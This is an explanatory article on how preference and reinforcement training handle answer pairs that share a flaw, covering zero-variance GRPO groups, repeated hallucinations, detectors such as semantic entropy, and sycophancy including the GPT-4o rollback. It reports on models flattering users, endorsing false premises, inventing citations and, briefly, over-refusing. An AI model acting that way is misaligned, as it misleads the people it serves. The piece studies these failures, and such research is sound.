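Even groups with some variation can have a weak effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 at a flaw rate of 50% and about 0.1 at 99%.

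Researchers call prompts where all the answers earn the same reward *zero-variance prompts*. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that these made up between about 30% and 99% of each batch when two Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics. That range includes prompts where every answer was right, which become common near the end of training. Prompts where every answer is wrong are typical of the start.

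*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect with 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. Training on these problems alone made the advantages vanish. The penalty for drifting from the original model then dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model close to the original.

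### Dropping the failed groups, or sampling more

The simplest fix is to drop these prompts. *DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards every group that is all right or all wrong and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. In its experiments, the model reached the same performance in less time. But in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling increased the compute needed for training without improving accuracy, and after about step 75 it held accuracy back. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that recently produced both right and wrong answers and uses them again. This greatly reduced the number of prompts whose answers all scored the same and sped up early progress, but the baseline eventually caught up.

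Dropping prompts may save computation, but it doesn't help with a flaw that all the answers share, because the dropped prompts are the ones where the flaw is most entrenched. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of DAPO and instead draws more answers for hard prompts, which raises the chance of finding a rare good one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling strengthens the average penalty on wrong answers far more than the average boost to right ones. The model learns to avoid the particular errors it has made but gets little extra help toward a correct answer.

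### Penalizing the whole group

Another approach, RL-ZVP by Le and colleagues, keeps the groups in which every answer is wrong and penalizes those answers by replacing their zero advantages with negative ones. The penalty is larger for tokens the model generated with high confidence and smaller for those with low confidence, so that the model can still explore alternatives. Similarly, groups in which every answer is right get positive advantages.

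Across six mathematics benchmarks and two model sizes, RL-ZVP's accuracy was an average of 4.0 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and up to 8.6 points higher on a single benchmark. It also beat two filtering methods on most benchmarks when those methods generated three to five times as many answers. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) later changed how the penalty is spread over the tokens, using an estimate of which tokens are likely to be correct. Its method, trained only on zero-variance groups, scored an average of 3.2 points higher than RL-ZVP.

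The gains were much smaller in a test by NVIDIA. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several fixes on small Qwen3.5 models trained on questions about images and then tested on text, image and video benchmarks. The baseline was GRPO with a buffer that brought hard questions back for further attempts. The table gives the range of gains over that baseline across two model sizes and the three kinds of benchmark.

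| Change to training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Twice as many answers per question | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| LENS, which penalizes confident wrong answers more | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Showing the model its own wrong answers, marked as wrong | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Showing one correct and one wrong answer, unmarked | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| Both kinds of extra prompt | 1.3 to 4.8 |

The table suggests that a gain of 4 points from penalties alone may not carry over to other settings. A penalty makes the penalized wrong answers less likely, but the freed probability can go to other wrong answers. The table doesn't refute the earlier result, because the NVIDIA team was testing rivals to its own method, and its models, data and baseline all differed from those of Le and colleagues.

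### Adding a correct answer from elsewhere

The largest gains in the table came from information the model had not produced itself. When fewer than half of a model's answers to a question were right, Lee and colleagues gave it a second version of the question that included a correct answer from a larger model, the teacher, and one of the model's own wrong answers, unlabeled and in random order. The model then wrote a new group of answers. Because it could sometimes work out which reasoning to trust, some were right and others wrong, which restored the contrast.

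When the prompt left out the wrong answer and contained only the teacher's correct one, the model copied that answer 87% of the time and ended up worse than the baseline on questions without hints.

The method clearly helped on questions where all eight of the model's original answers had failed. Of those that came up again during training, the 2-billion-parameter model later reached a success rate of at least half on 28% without hints in the prompt, compared with 4% for the baseline. Some of that 4% presumably reflects learning from other questions, and some of it chance, since a model that solves a question 10% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

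The method is limited to questions the teacher can answer correctly. As the models being trained got larger, more of the questions they still failed were ones the teacher failed too.

All of these repairs to failed groups also need something to mark the answers as wrong. In these experiments, a program or judging model compared each answer with a known solution. For eight answers about naps that all cite invented papers, the reward may come from a model trained on comparisons between answers with the same fault. That model could give the clearest fabrication a high score, and then neither a filter nor a group penalty would treat the prompt as a failure.

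## Factual errors that both answers share

Two wrong answers to a factual question may share an error or contain different ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example in which a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation, then three different wrong birthdays. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a more consistent error. When researchers asked chatbots to select genes from a table, Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that looked like gene names but were not in the table, and it kept returning such identifiers when the request was repeated. ChatGPT and Gemini returned no such identifiers.

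If both answers give the same wrong birthday, the date can't influence an annotator's choice between them. If they give different wrong birthdays, an annotator who looks up the real one could prefer the answer with the closer date. So whether different errors count as a shared flaw depends on how f measures the flaw. The two answers score the same if f only marks them right or wrong, but not if it counts how many days off each date is.

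### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They first took the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. They then drew 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5, a fairly low setting that still allows some variation. Two answers counted as equivalent if each implied the other. A wrong greedy answer was a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples were equivalent to it, and an *inconsistent error* if at least one was not.

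The questions came from two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). The nine models were five versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four versions of Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors but repeated a larger share of them.

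Agreement across 15 samples doesn't prove that a model always gives the same answer. If a wrong answer had a probability of 82%, all 15 samples would still agree on it about 5% of the time, and both answers in a pair would contain the error only 67% of the time. For a one-token answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If there is only one competing answer, an error with a probability of 82% drops to 68%, and both answers contain it in 46% of pairs. An error at 99% drops only to 91%, and both answers still contain it in 83% of pairs. A developer who samples at a higher temperature will get some contrast on questions with self-consistent errors, but little on those with the most entrenched errors.

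### Why agreement between samples doesn't expose them

Sampling several answers and seeing whether they agree is one way to look for errors without checking facts. *Semantic entropy* does this by grouping answers by meaning and computing −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all agree have an entropy of 0, while ten that split into groups of 5, 3 and 2 have an entropy of 1.03, which suggests guessing.

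Tan and colleagues tested this and three other kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built two test sets with the same number of errors, all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other, and added an equal number of correct answers to each. The table shows the range of results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random wrong answer than to a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

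| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over 10 samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's hidden representation | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy is close to zero when a model keeps repeating an answer, whether true or false, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. Some results fell below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary in meaning between samples, while self-consistent errors hardly ever do. The researchers had selected these errors for their agreement, so their lack of variation was almost inevitable.

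A probe is a small neural network trained to recognize wrong answers from the model's internal numbers. Its result is more informative because it doesn't use agreement, yet it still performed worse on self-consistent errors. Adding a probe of a second model's representation improved detection in every case, which fits the finding that different models seldom repeat each other's errors.

In longer answers, one fabrication can also lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. These follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as common as the initial ones, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. An answer about naps that invents a paper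 may therefore also invent its sample size and results with little sign of uncertainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found lower entropy for fabricated citations than for real ones, so only looking citations up in an outside source would help.

A developer could use disagreement between the two answers to find factual questions to check, but this filter would miss questions where both answers contain the same error.

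### Newer models

More recent work has tested GPT, Claude and reasoning models, although no study repeats Tan and colleagues' measurement exactly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed GPT-4.1 answers that students in a graduate course had collected, with 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. By these figures, at least 23% of random pairs would share the same wrong letter. In a smaller check with ten answers per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong.

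Some of this agreement comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority choice kept the same content on only 56% of the questions tested. A bias toward a particular letter can be mistaken for confidence in a fact. This bias can't affect open questions, such as the one about naps, because they have no lettered options.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, distinguishes identical errors from different ones. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so Althoubi compared the two modes in the same model. Each model answered each problem eight times at temperature 0.6. The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, as a range across the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

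| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.30–0.38 | 0.49–0.51 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.16–0.22 | 0.25–0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |

Reasoning raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons. Because the models solve more problems when they reason, the wrong answers in the two modes came from different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the test on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Matches were still more common with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, especially on the small AMC set, but the direction is consistent.

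Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. With reasoning on, fewer pairs would have two wrong answers, but those two answers would match more often. In the table, two wrong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, usually differed from each other even with reasoning on.

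How much wrong answers cluster also depends on the choice of questions. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) considered only questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong. Its estimates imply that on a typical such question, one wrong answer accounted for 67% to 75% of all wrong answers, depending on the model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used a setup closer to a training pair. For each of 4,326 short factual questions, they drew two independent answers from each of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system returned the first answer if they were and declined to answer otherwise. This reduced wrong answers for every model, so some errors varied between samples, but it also discarded some correct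 answers. If the consistency check worked, any wrong answer that passed was one the model had given twice.

Factual errors remain common on hard questions. *HalluHard* (2026) is a test built from multi-turn conversations. On its research questions, the hallucination rate was 75% for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and 84% for Claude Opus 4.5. With web search, the rates were 53% and 30%. These figures don't show whether a second sample would repeat the same falsehood.

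### Where repeated falsehoods come from

Tan and colleagues suggested that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they left the cause open. Misconceptions are the simplest case. If most texts that mention a subject repeat the same mistake, a model trained to predict those texts will tend to repeat it too.

A model can also make an error that no text contains, by following an association that is much more common than the correct one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity." Asked to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, a model may still answer Einstein, because training texts link him to the theory so often. In the paper's mathematical account, the odds of the wrong answer grow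 as its association becomes more frequent relative to the correct one. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the candidates, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact.

One study tested the idea on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Between 2.5% and 37% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors persisted even when the model could state the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. A strong association is present every time the model reads the prompt, so it could plausibly produce the same error in both answers.

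Missing knowledge causes errors in a different way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a model trained only to predict text will hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model then generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. No classifier can recognize an arbitrary birthday it has never seen, and a model that generates birthdays has the same difficulty.

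This explains why the model doesn't produce the right birthday, but not why it doesn't say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute that partly to benchmarks. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards even a guess with a 5% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to keep the ones that guess.

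A guessed birthday may differ from one sample to the next, as in OpenAI's example, while a strong association or misconception is more likely to produce the same error again. In both cases, the pair contains neither a correct answer nor an admission of ignorance.

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the surrounding prompt. Llama 3.1 had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Such changes produced errors on roughly 4% to 14% of these questions, and the model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of those errors. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that high-certainty errors of this kind also occur in larger models and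 in models trained to follow instructions.

### How rarely a pair contains the right answer

Simhi and colleagues' results also allow a rough count of mixed pairs. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters many short factual questions, taking one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 to each question. On TriviaQA, the models got 29–32% of questions wrong all six times and only 3.4–3.8% sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from web searches, the shares were 60–64% and 4.7–5.3%.

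Six answers make 15 pairs. At most nine of those can be mixed, with one right answer and one wrong, which happens when three answers are right and three are wrong. So mixed pairs make up at most about 2% to 3% of all pairs, and pairs with two wrong answers outnumber them by at least twelve to one. The correlation ρ is at least 0.93, much higher than the 0.63 implied by Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2.

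The low temperature explains some of this, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) found the same problem at temperature 1. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. A thousand failures in a row suggest that the chance of a correct answer is below about 0.3%, so fewer than about 0.6% of answer pairs on such a question would contain one right answer and one wrong one.

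For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet a classifier applied to its hidden representation ranked that answer above every wrong one the model had given. Sampling would almost never show an annotator the correct answer, even though the hidden representation contained information that favored it.

These calculations treat the two answers as independent draws from probabilities that depend only on the question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) supports this for open-weight models, where a model's tendency to favor certain answers to each question accounted for nearly all the agreement among wrong answers. This tendency explained less of the agreement for GPT-4.1, but that model's answers were sampled with a different setup.

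The larger uncertainty is how well question-answering tests represent preference data. All these studies counted repeated errors, but none counted how many pairs in a training set share one. Preference prompts include requests for poems, advice and code, where a single fact may not matter, and developers may draw the two answers from different models. Long answers can also share one false claim and differ in another. Any estimate of how many training pairs contain the same factual error in both answers is therefore an inference. The figures above are better evidence that shared errors are common on hard factual questions than of how common they are in any particular dataset.

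### What decides the label when both answers are wrong

When the same error appears in both answers, the label depends on other differences, such as clarity, length, tone or how confident the answer sounds. The annotator may not even notice the error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgments of factual errors with those of experts. The crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained them, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. The experts also found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity.

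The study measured whether people notice errors, so it doesn't directly show how they choose between two wrong answers. It does suggest that a confident tone can help an answer win by making readers trust the answer more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which reviews the causes of hallucination, argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

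Such a preference can do harm even when the pair contains no information about the fact. Suppose both nap answers cite the same invented paper, but A presents it as established and B adds that the reference may be wrong. A has a confidence of 1 and B has 0.4. If the annotator prefers A, one training step of the kind used in the worked example raises the confidence weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. A now scores 0.3 and B scores 0.12. A third answer, "I don't know of any such study," has a confidence of 0, so it scores 0 and comes last.

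An annotator who valued B's warning would move the weight in the opposite direction, so pairs like this can also teach caution. Which way the weight moves depends on the annotator and the instructions, which for InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. Caution can also lead a model to refuse questions wrongly. The rate of wrong refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% when the 2023 researchers prompted a model to be less assertive.

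When the two answers make different errors, an annotator can in principle prefer the one closer to the truth. If one answer gets a birthday wrong by a day and the other by 20 years, an annotator who knows the date can choose the first, and training on wrong answers ranked this way may help. An annotator who doesn't look up the date will choose on style, and DPO will then make one wrong date more likely and the other less likely for reasons unrelated to the dates. If the answers cite two different invented papers, even a careful search may not help, because neither paper exists and there may be no sense in which one is closer to the truth.

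## Sycophancy that both answers share

A sycophantic answer usually accepts a mistake or a flattering assumption in the user's prompt. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything in it that encourages one to agree also encourages the other. Preference training can make a model sycophantic because annotators preferred the agreeable answer to a candid one, or because the pairs rarely contained a candid answer. These two causes need different repairs, even though the resulting models may look identical.

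### One false premise, two kinds of pair

Suppose a user writes: "Antibiotics cleared up my last cold, and I have some amoxicillin left over. Should I take it twice a day or three times?" Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the premise is false. The model could give any of these answers:

- A praises the user for acting early and gives a clear dosing schedule.
- B gives the same schedule in a muddled paragraph.
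- C is as clear as A, but explains that amoxicillin won't help with a cold and advises against taking it.

This example adds a feature to the simple reward model from the nap example. The feature is 1 if the answer accepts the premise and 0 if it doesn't. All weights start at zero. The table shows how one training step changes the weight on this feature.

| Pair | Annotator picks | Change in agreement weight |
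|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | +0.5 |
| A and C | C | −0.5 |
| A and B | A | 0 |
| A and B | B | 0 |

The result of comparing A with C, the candid answer, depends on the annotator. A pharmacist would pick C, and a contractor told to check the premise first might too. But A and B are both sycophantic, so a pharmacist's label for that pair is no more useful than anyone else's. Exposing the shared flaw requires either including a candid answer in the pair or letting the annotator reject both.

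The wrong remedy can make sycophancy worse. Suppose a developer adds candid answers to the pairs but keeps annotators who choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. The reward model learned nothing about agreement from pairs like A and B, but from the new pairs it learns to score agreeable answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points.

The candid answer also has to deserve to win. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to challenge users' premises and found many of its challenges superficial. One user had discovered that her boyfriend had lied about his birth year and was ten years older than she was. GPT-4o questioned whether he was entirely to blame and suggested she think about why the age difference bothered her. An annotator would be right to reject that answer, but the label would then count against challenging the user.

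A developer with a sycophantic model can find out which problem it has by collecting the pairs whose prompts contain a false premise, then counting how many include a candid answer and how often that answer won.

### When a candid answer loses

The best-known early evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, described each pair with 23 features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the annotator chose. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out pairs correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's beliefs were somewhat more likely to win, but so were truthful answers. A regression like this can detect a preference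 for agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user more than the other does.

More recent work suggests that the preference is weak and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They had a language model grade answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said. The table compares the preferred answer with the other one in three datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data, the Chatbot Arena data comes from a public site where users vote between two chatbots, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

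| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. In the first two datasets, part of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won by about 14 percentage points. On false claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. How much annotators reward flattery therefore seems to depend a lot on who they are and what they are asked to do.

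AI judges may favor sycophantic answers more than people do. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and produced a more agreeable and a less agreeable version of each answer. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. Newer judges may differ, but developers can't assume that replacing annotators with a language model removes the bias.

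Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when such a bias reaches the reward model. For a prompt x with a false premise, they look only at mixed pairs, with one answer that accepts the premise and one that corrects it, and define

B(x) = average of log [P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)].

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B(x) is positive. Pairs like A and B don't enter the formula.

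B(x) can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons, because a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, which warns of a dangerous allergic reaction, only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But each 60% win rate contributes about 0.41 and the 1% win rate contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favors correction.

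Two users with opposite misconceptions can both get agreement, so the bias doesn't have to favor one side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may find supportive answers more pleasant, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, had the largest margin on false moral claims. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

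To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed the model to endorse the user's error in 64 answers and correct it in another 64, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

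They then tested whether this gap predicts behavior. A language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

The 30–40% figure describes cases where a correction is available, because the researchers deliberately generated one. On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward favored the correction, so a model that sometimes corrected the user would learn to do so more often. If the model never corrected the user, there would be no correction to reward. These prompts were factual questions with known answers, and the proportions may be different for advice.

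Shapira and colleagues also derive a fix that subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that accepts a false premise. They set the penalty just high enough to keep agreement from rising during training, so a model that accepted 90% of false premises before training will still accept 90% afterward. A larger penalty could lower the rate, provided the model sometimes writes candid answers.

### How often models go along with the user

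Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure sycophancy on questions with no simple right answer. One of its measures is *accepting the framing*, or taking on the user's assumptions without questioning them. For example, a longboarder who had had some bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. A person replied that the fear was healthy, while GPT-4o offered tips. Across 3,027 requests for advice, eight models accepted the framing 90% of the time on average, compared with 60% for people.

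Other kinds of sycophancy are less common. ELEPHANT also includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users judged all of these posters to be at fault. The models sided with the posters 42% of the time on average, and individual models' rates ranged from 18% to 65%. At a rate of 42%, only one answer would side with the poster in up to 49% of pairs.

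Rankings of models by sycophancy also depend on the benchmark. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answer when the user objects.

For training pairs, the most relevant sycophancy rate is the one just before preference training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three benchmarks on successive versions of three small open models. After the imitation step, the models accepted the framing of ELEPHANT's advice questions in 89.5% to 95.9% of answers. People did so in 63.3% of answers, as scored by the same AI judge.

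Preference training then changed little overall. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This could be because few pairs contained a candid answer, or because the annotators had no strong preference. Different measures could also move in opposite directions. For OLMo 3, DPO cut acceptance of the framing from 89.5% to 81.1% but raised emotional validation, meaning reassurance and sympathy, from 83.9% to 89.5%.

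On SycEval, the models that had finished only the imitation step abandoned a correct answer after 80–87% of objections on medical questions, compared with 28–47% on mathematics. Preference data about medicine would therefore probably contain fewer candid answers to pushback than data about mathematics.

Information about the user can raise the rate further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Because a profile is part of the prompt, it would affect both answers in a pair.

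### Estimating how many pairs share the flaw

A direct count would sort training pairs by whether both answers are sycophantic, only the preferred one is, only the rejected one is, or neither is. Bharadwaj and colleagues tabulated 2,500 pairs of reward-model training data this way for the biases they studied, but they mainly discuss the pairs where the answers differed.

The ties that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found don't show how many pairs contain two sycophantic answers either. Two answers can be equally agreeable because both are right to agree with the user, or because both challenge the user. Two sycophantic answers can also get different grades if one openly endorses a false claim and the other only implies that it is true.

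Cheng and colleagues looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating than the rejected ones but no more likely to accept the user's framing. This could be because both answers usually accepted it, or because annotators didn't care whether they did.

The benchmark rates give an estimate of how often both answers to an advice question accept the framing. If a model accepts it with average probability p, two answers sampled independently from that model both accept it at least p² of the time, because their correlation ρ can't be negative.

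Accepting the framing is often fine, so the more important questions are the 36.7% where a person challenged it. OLMo 3 accepted the framing on 89.5% of all questions, and at most 63.3 of those percentage points can come from questions where the person also accepted it. The other 26.2 points must come from questions where the person challenged it, so OLMo 3 accepted the framing on at least 71% of those. The table applies the same calculation to all three models after the imitation step.

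| Model | Accepts framing, all questions | Both answers accept | Accepts framing where a person challenged it | Both answers accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 89.5% | at least 80% | at least 71% | at least 51% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 91.1% | at least 83% | at least 76% | at least 57% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95.9% | at least 92% | at least 89% | at least 79% |

So on advice questions where a person saw something to challenge, probably at least half the pairs would contain no answer that challenges it. In up to 41% of OLMo 3's pairs on these questions, only one of the two answers could challenge it, compared with at most 20% of Tülu 3's.

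The estimate assumes that both answers come independently from the same model and that sampled answers accept the framing about as often as the tested ones did. It also assumes that the framing deserved a challenge if one person objected to it, which won't always be true. The estimate covers only advice, but a preference dataset also contains requests for code, summaries and poems. Many of these have no premise to challenge, so the share across a whole dataset would be lower.

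Removing sycophantic pairs might not be enough, because models can become more sycophantic from pairs in which neither answer flatters anyone. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pushback 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards, although its DPO data contained no obvious examples of this behavior. In half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to pushback. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on it with the preferred and rejected answers swapped produced 0.6%.

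Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect for the same DPO stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used a different test, with open questions and objections that included invented citations, and the rate was already high before DPO. Neither result shows that annotators liked flattery. In the Qwen pairs, the model's size decided which answer counted as preferred.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

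The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

A thumbs-down is an absolute rating that a user can give without seeing a better answer, so it could in principle penalize a flaw that all of a model's answers share. But a user who likes flattery will give it a thumbs-up. These ratings also reflect a first reaction. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

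Before the launch, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. The users seemed to like the new version, but approval alone can't distinguish a helpful answer from a flattering one. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one, so a comparison between them could have exposed the change. OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the right signals to show it.

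A side-by-side test would not have revealed any sycophancy that the two versions shared. OpenAI described the version it restored as having "more balanced" responses, which also only compares one version with the other.

OpenAI's other checks missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

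The account therefore fits a preference for agreement better than a shortage of candid answers. It doesn't describe the answers used in training or what the main reward signal consisted of, so many of those answers may have shared the flaw. But if that signal had been limiting sycophancy, it must have distinguished more sycophantic answers from less sycophantic ones. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

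## What a model can still learn from two flawed answers

A model can still learn from two poor answers if one is better than the other. The label shows which differences are improvements, and training on it can lead the model to produce answers better than either one. If this works reliably, developers have less reason to worry about pairs in which both answers are flawed.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the quality gap between two answers (the "delta") can be enough to improve a model, even when the better answer is no better than what the model already writes. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, removed all answers written by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

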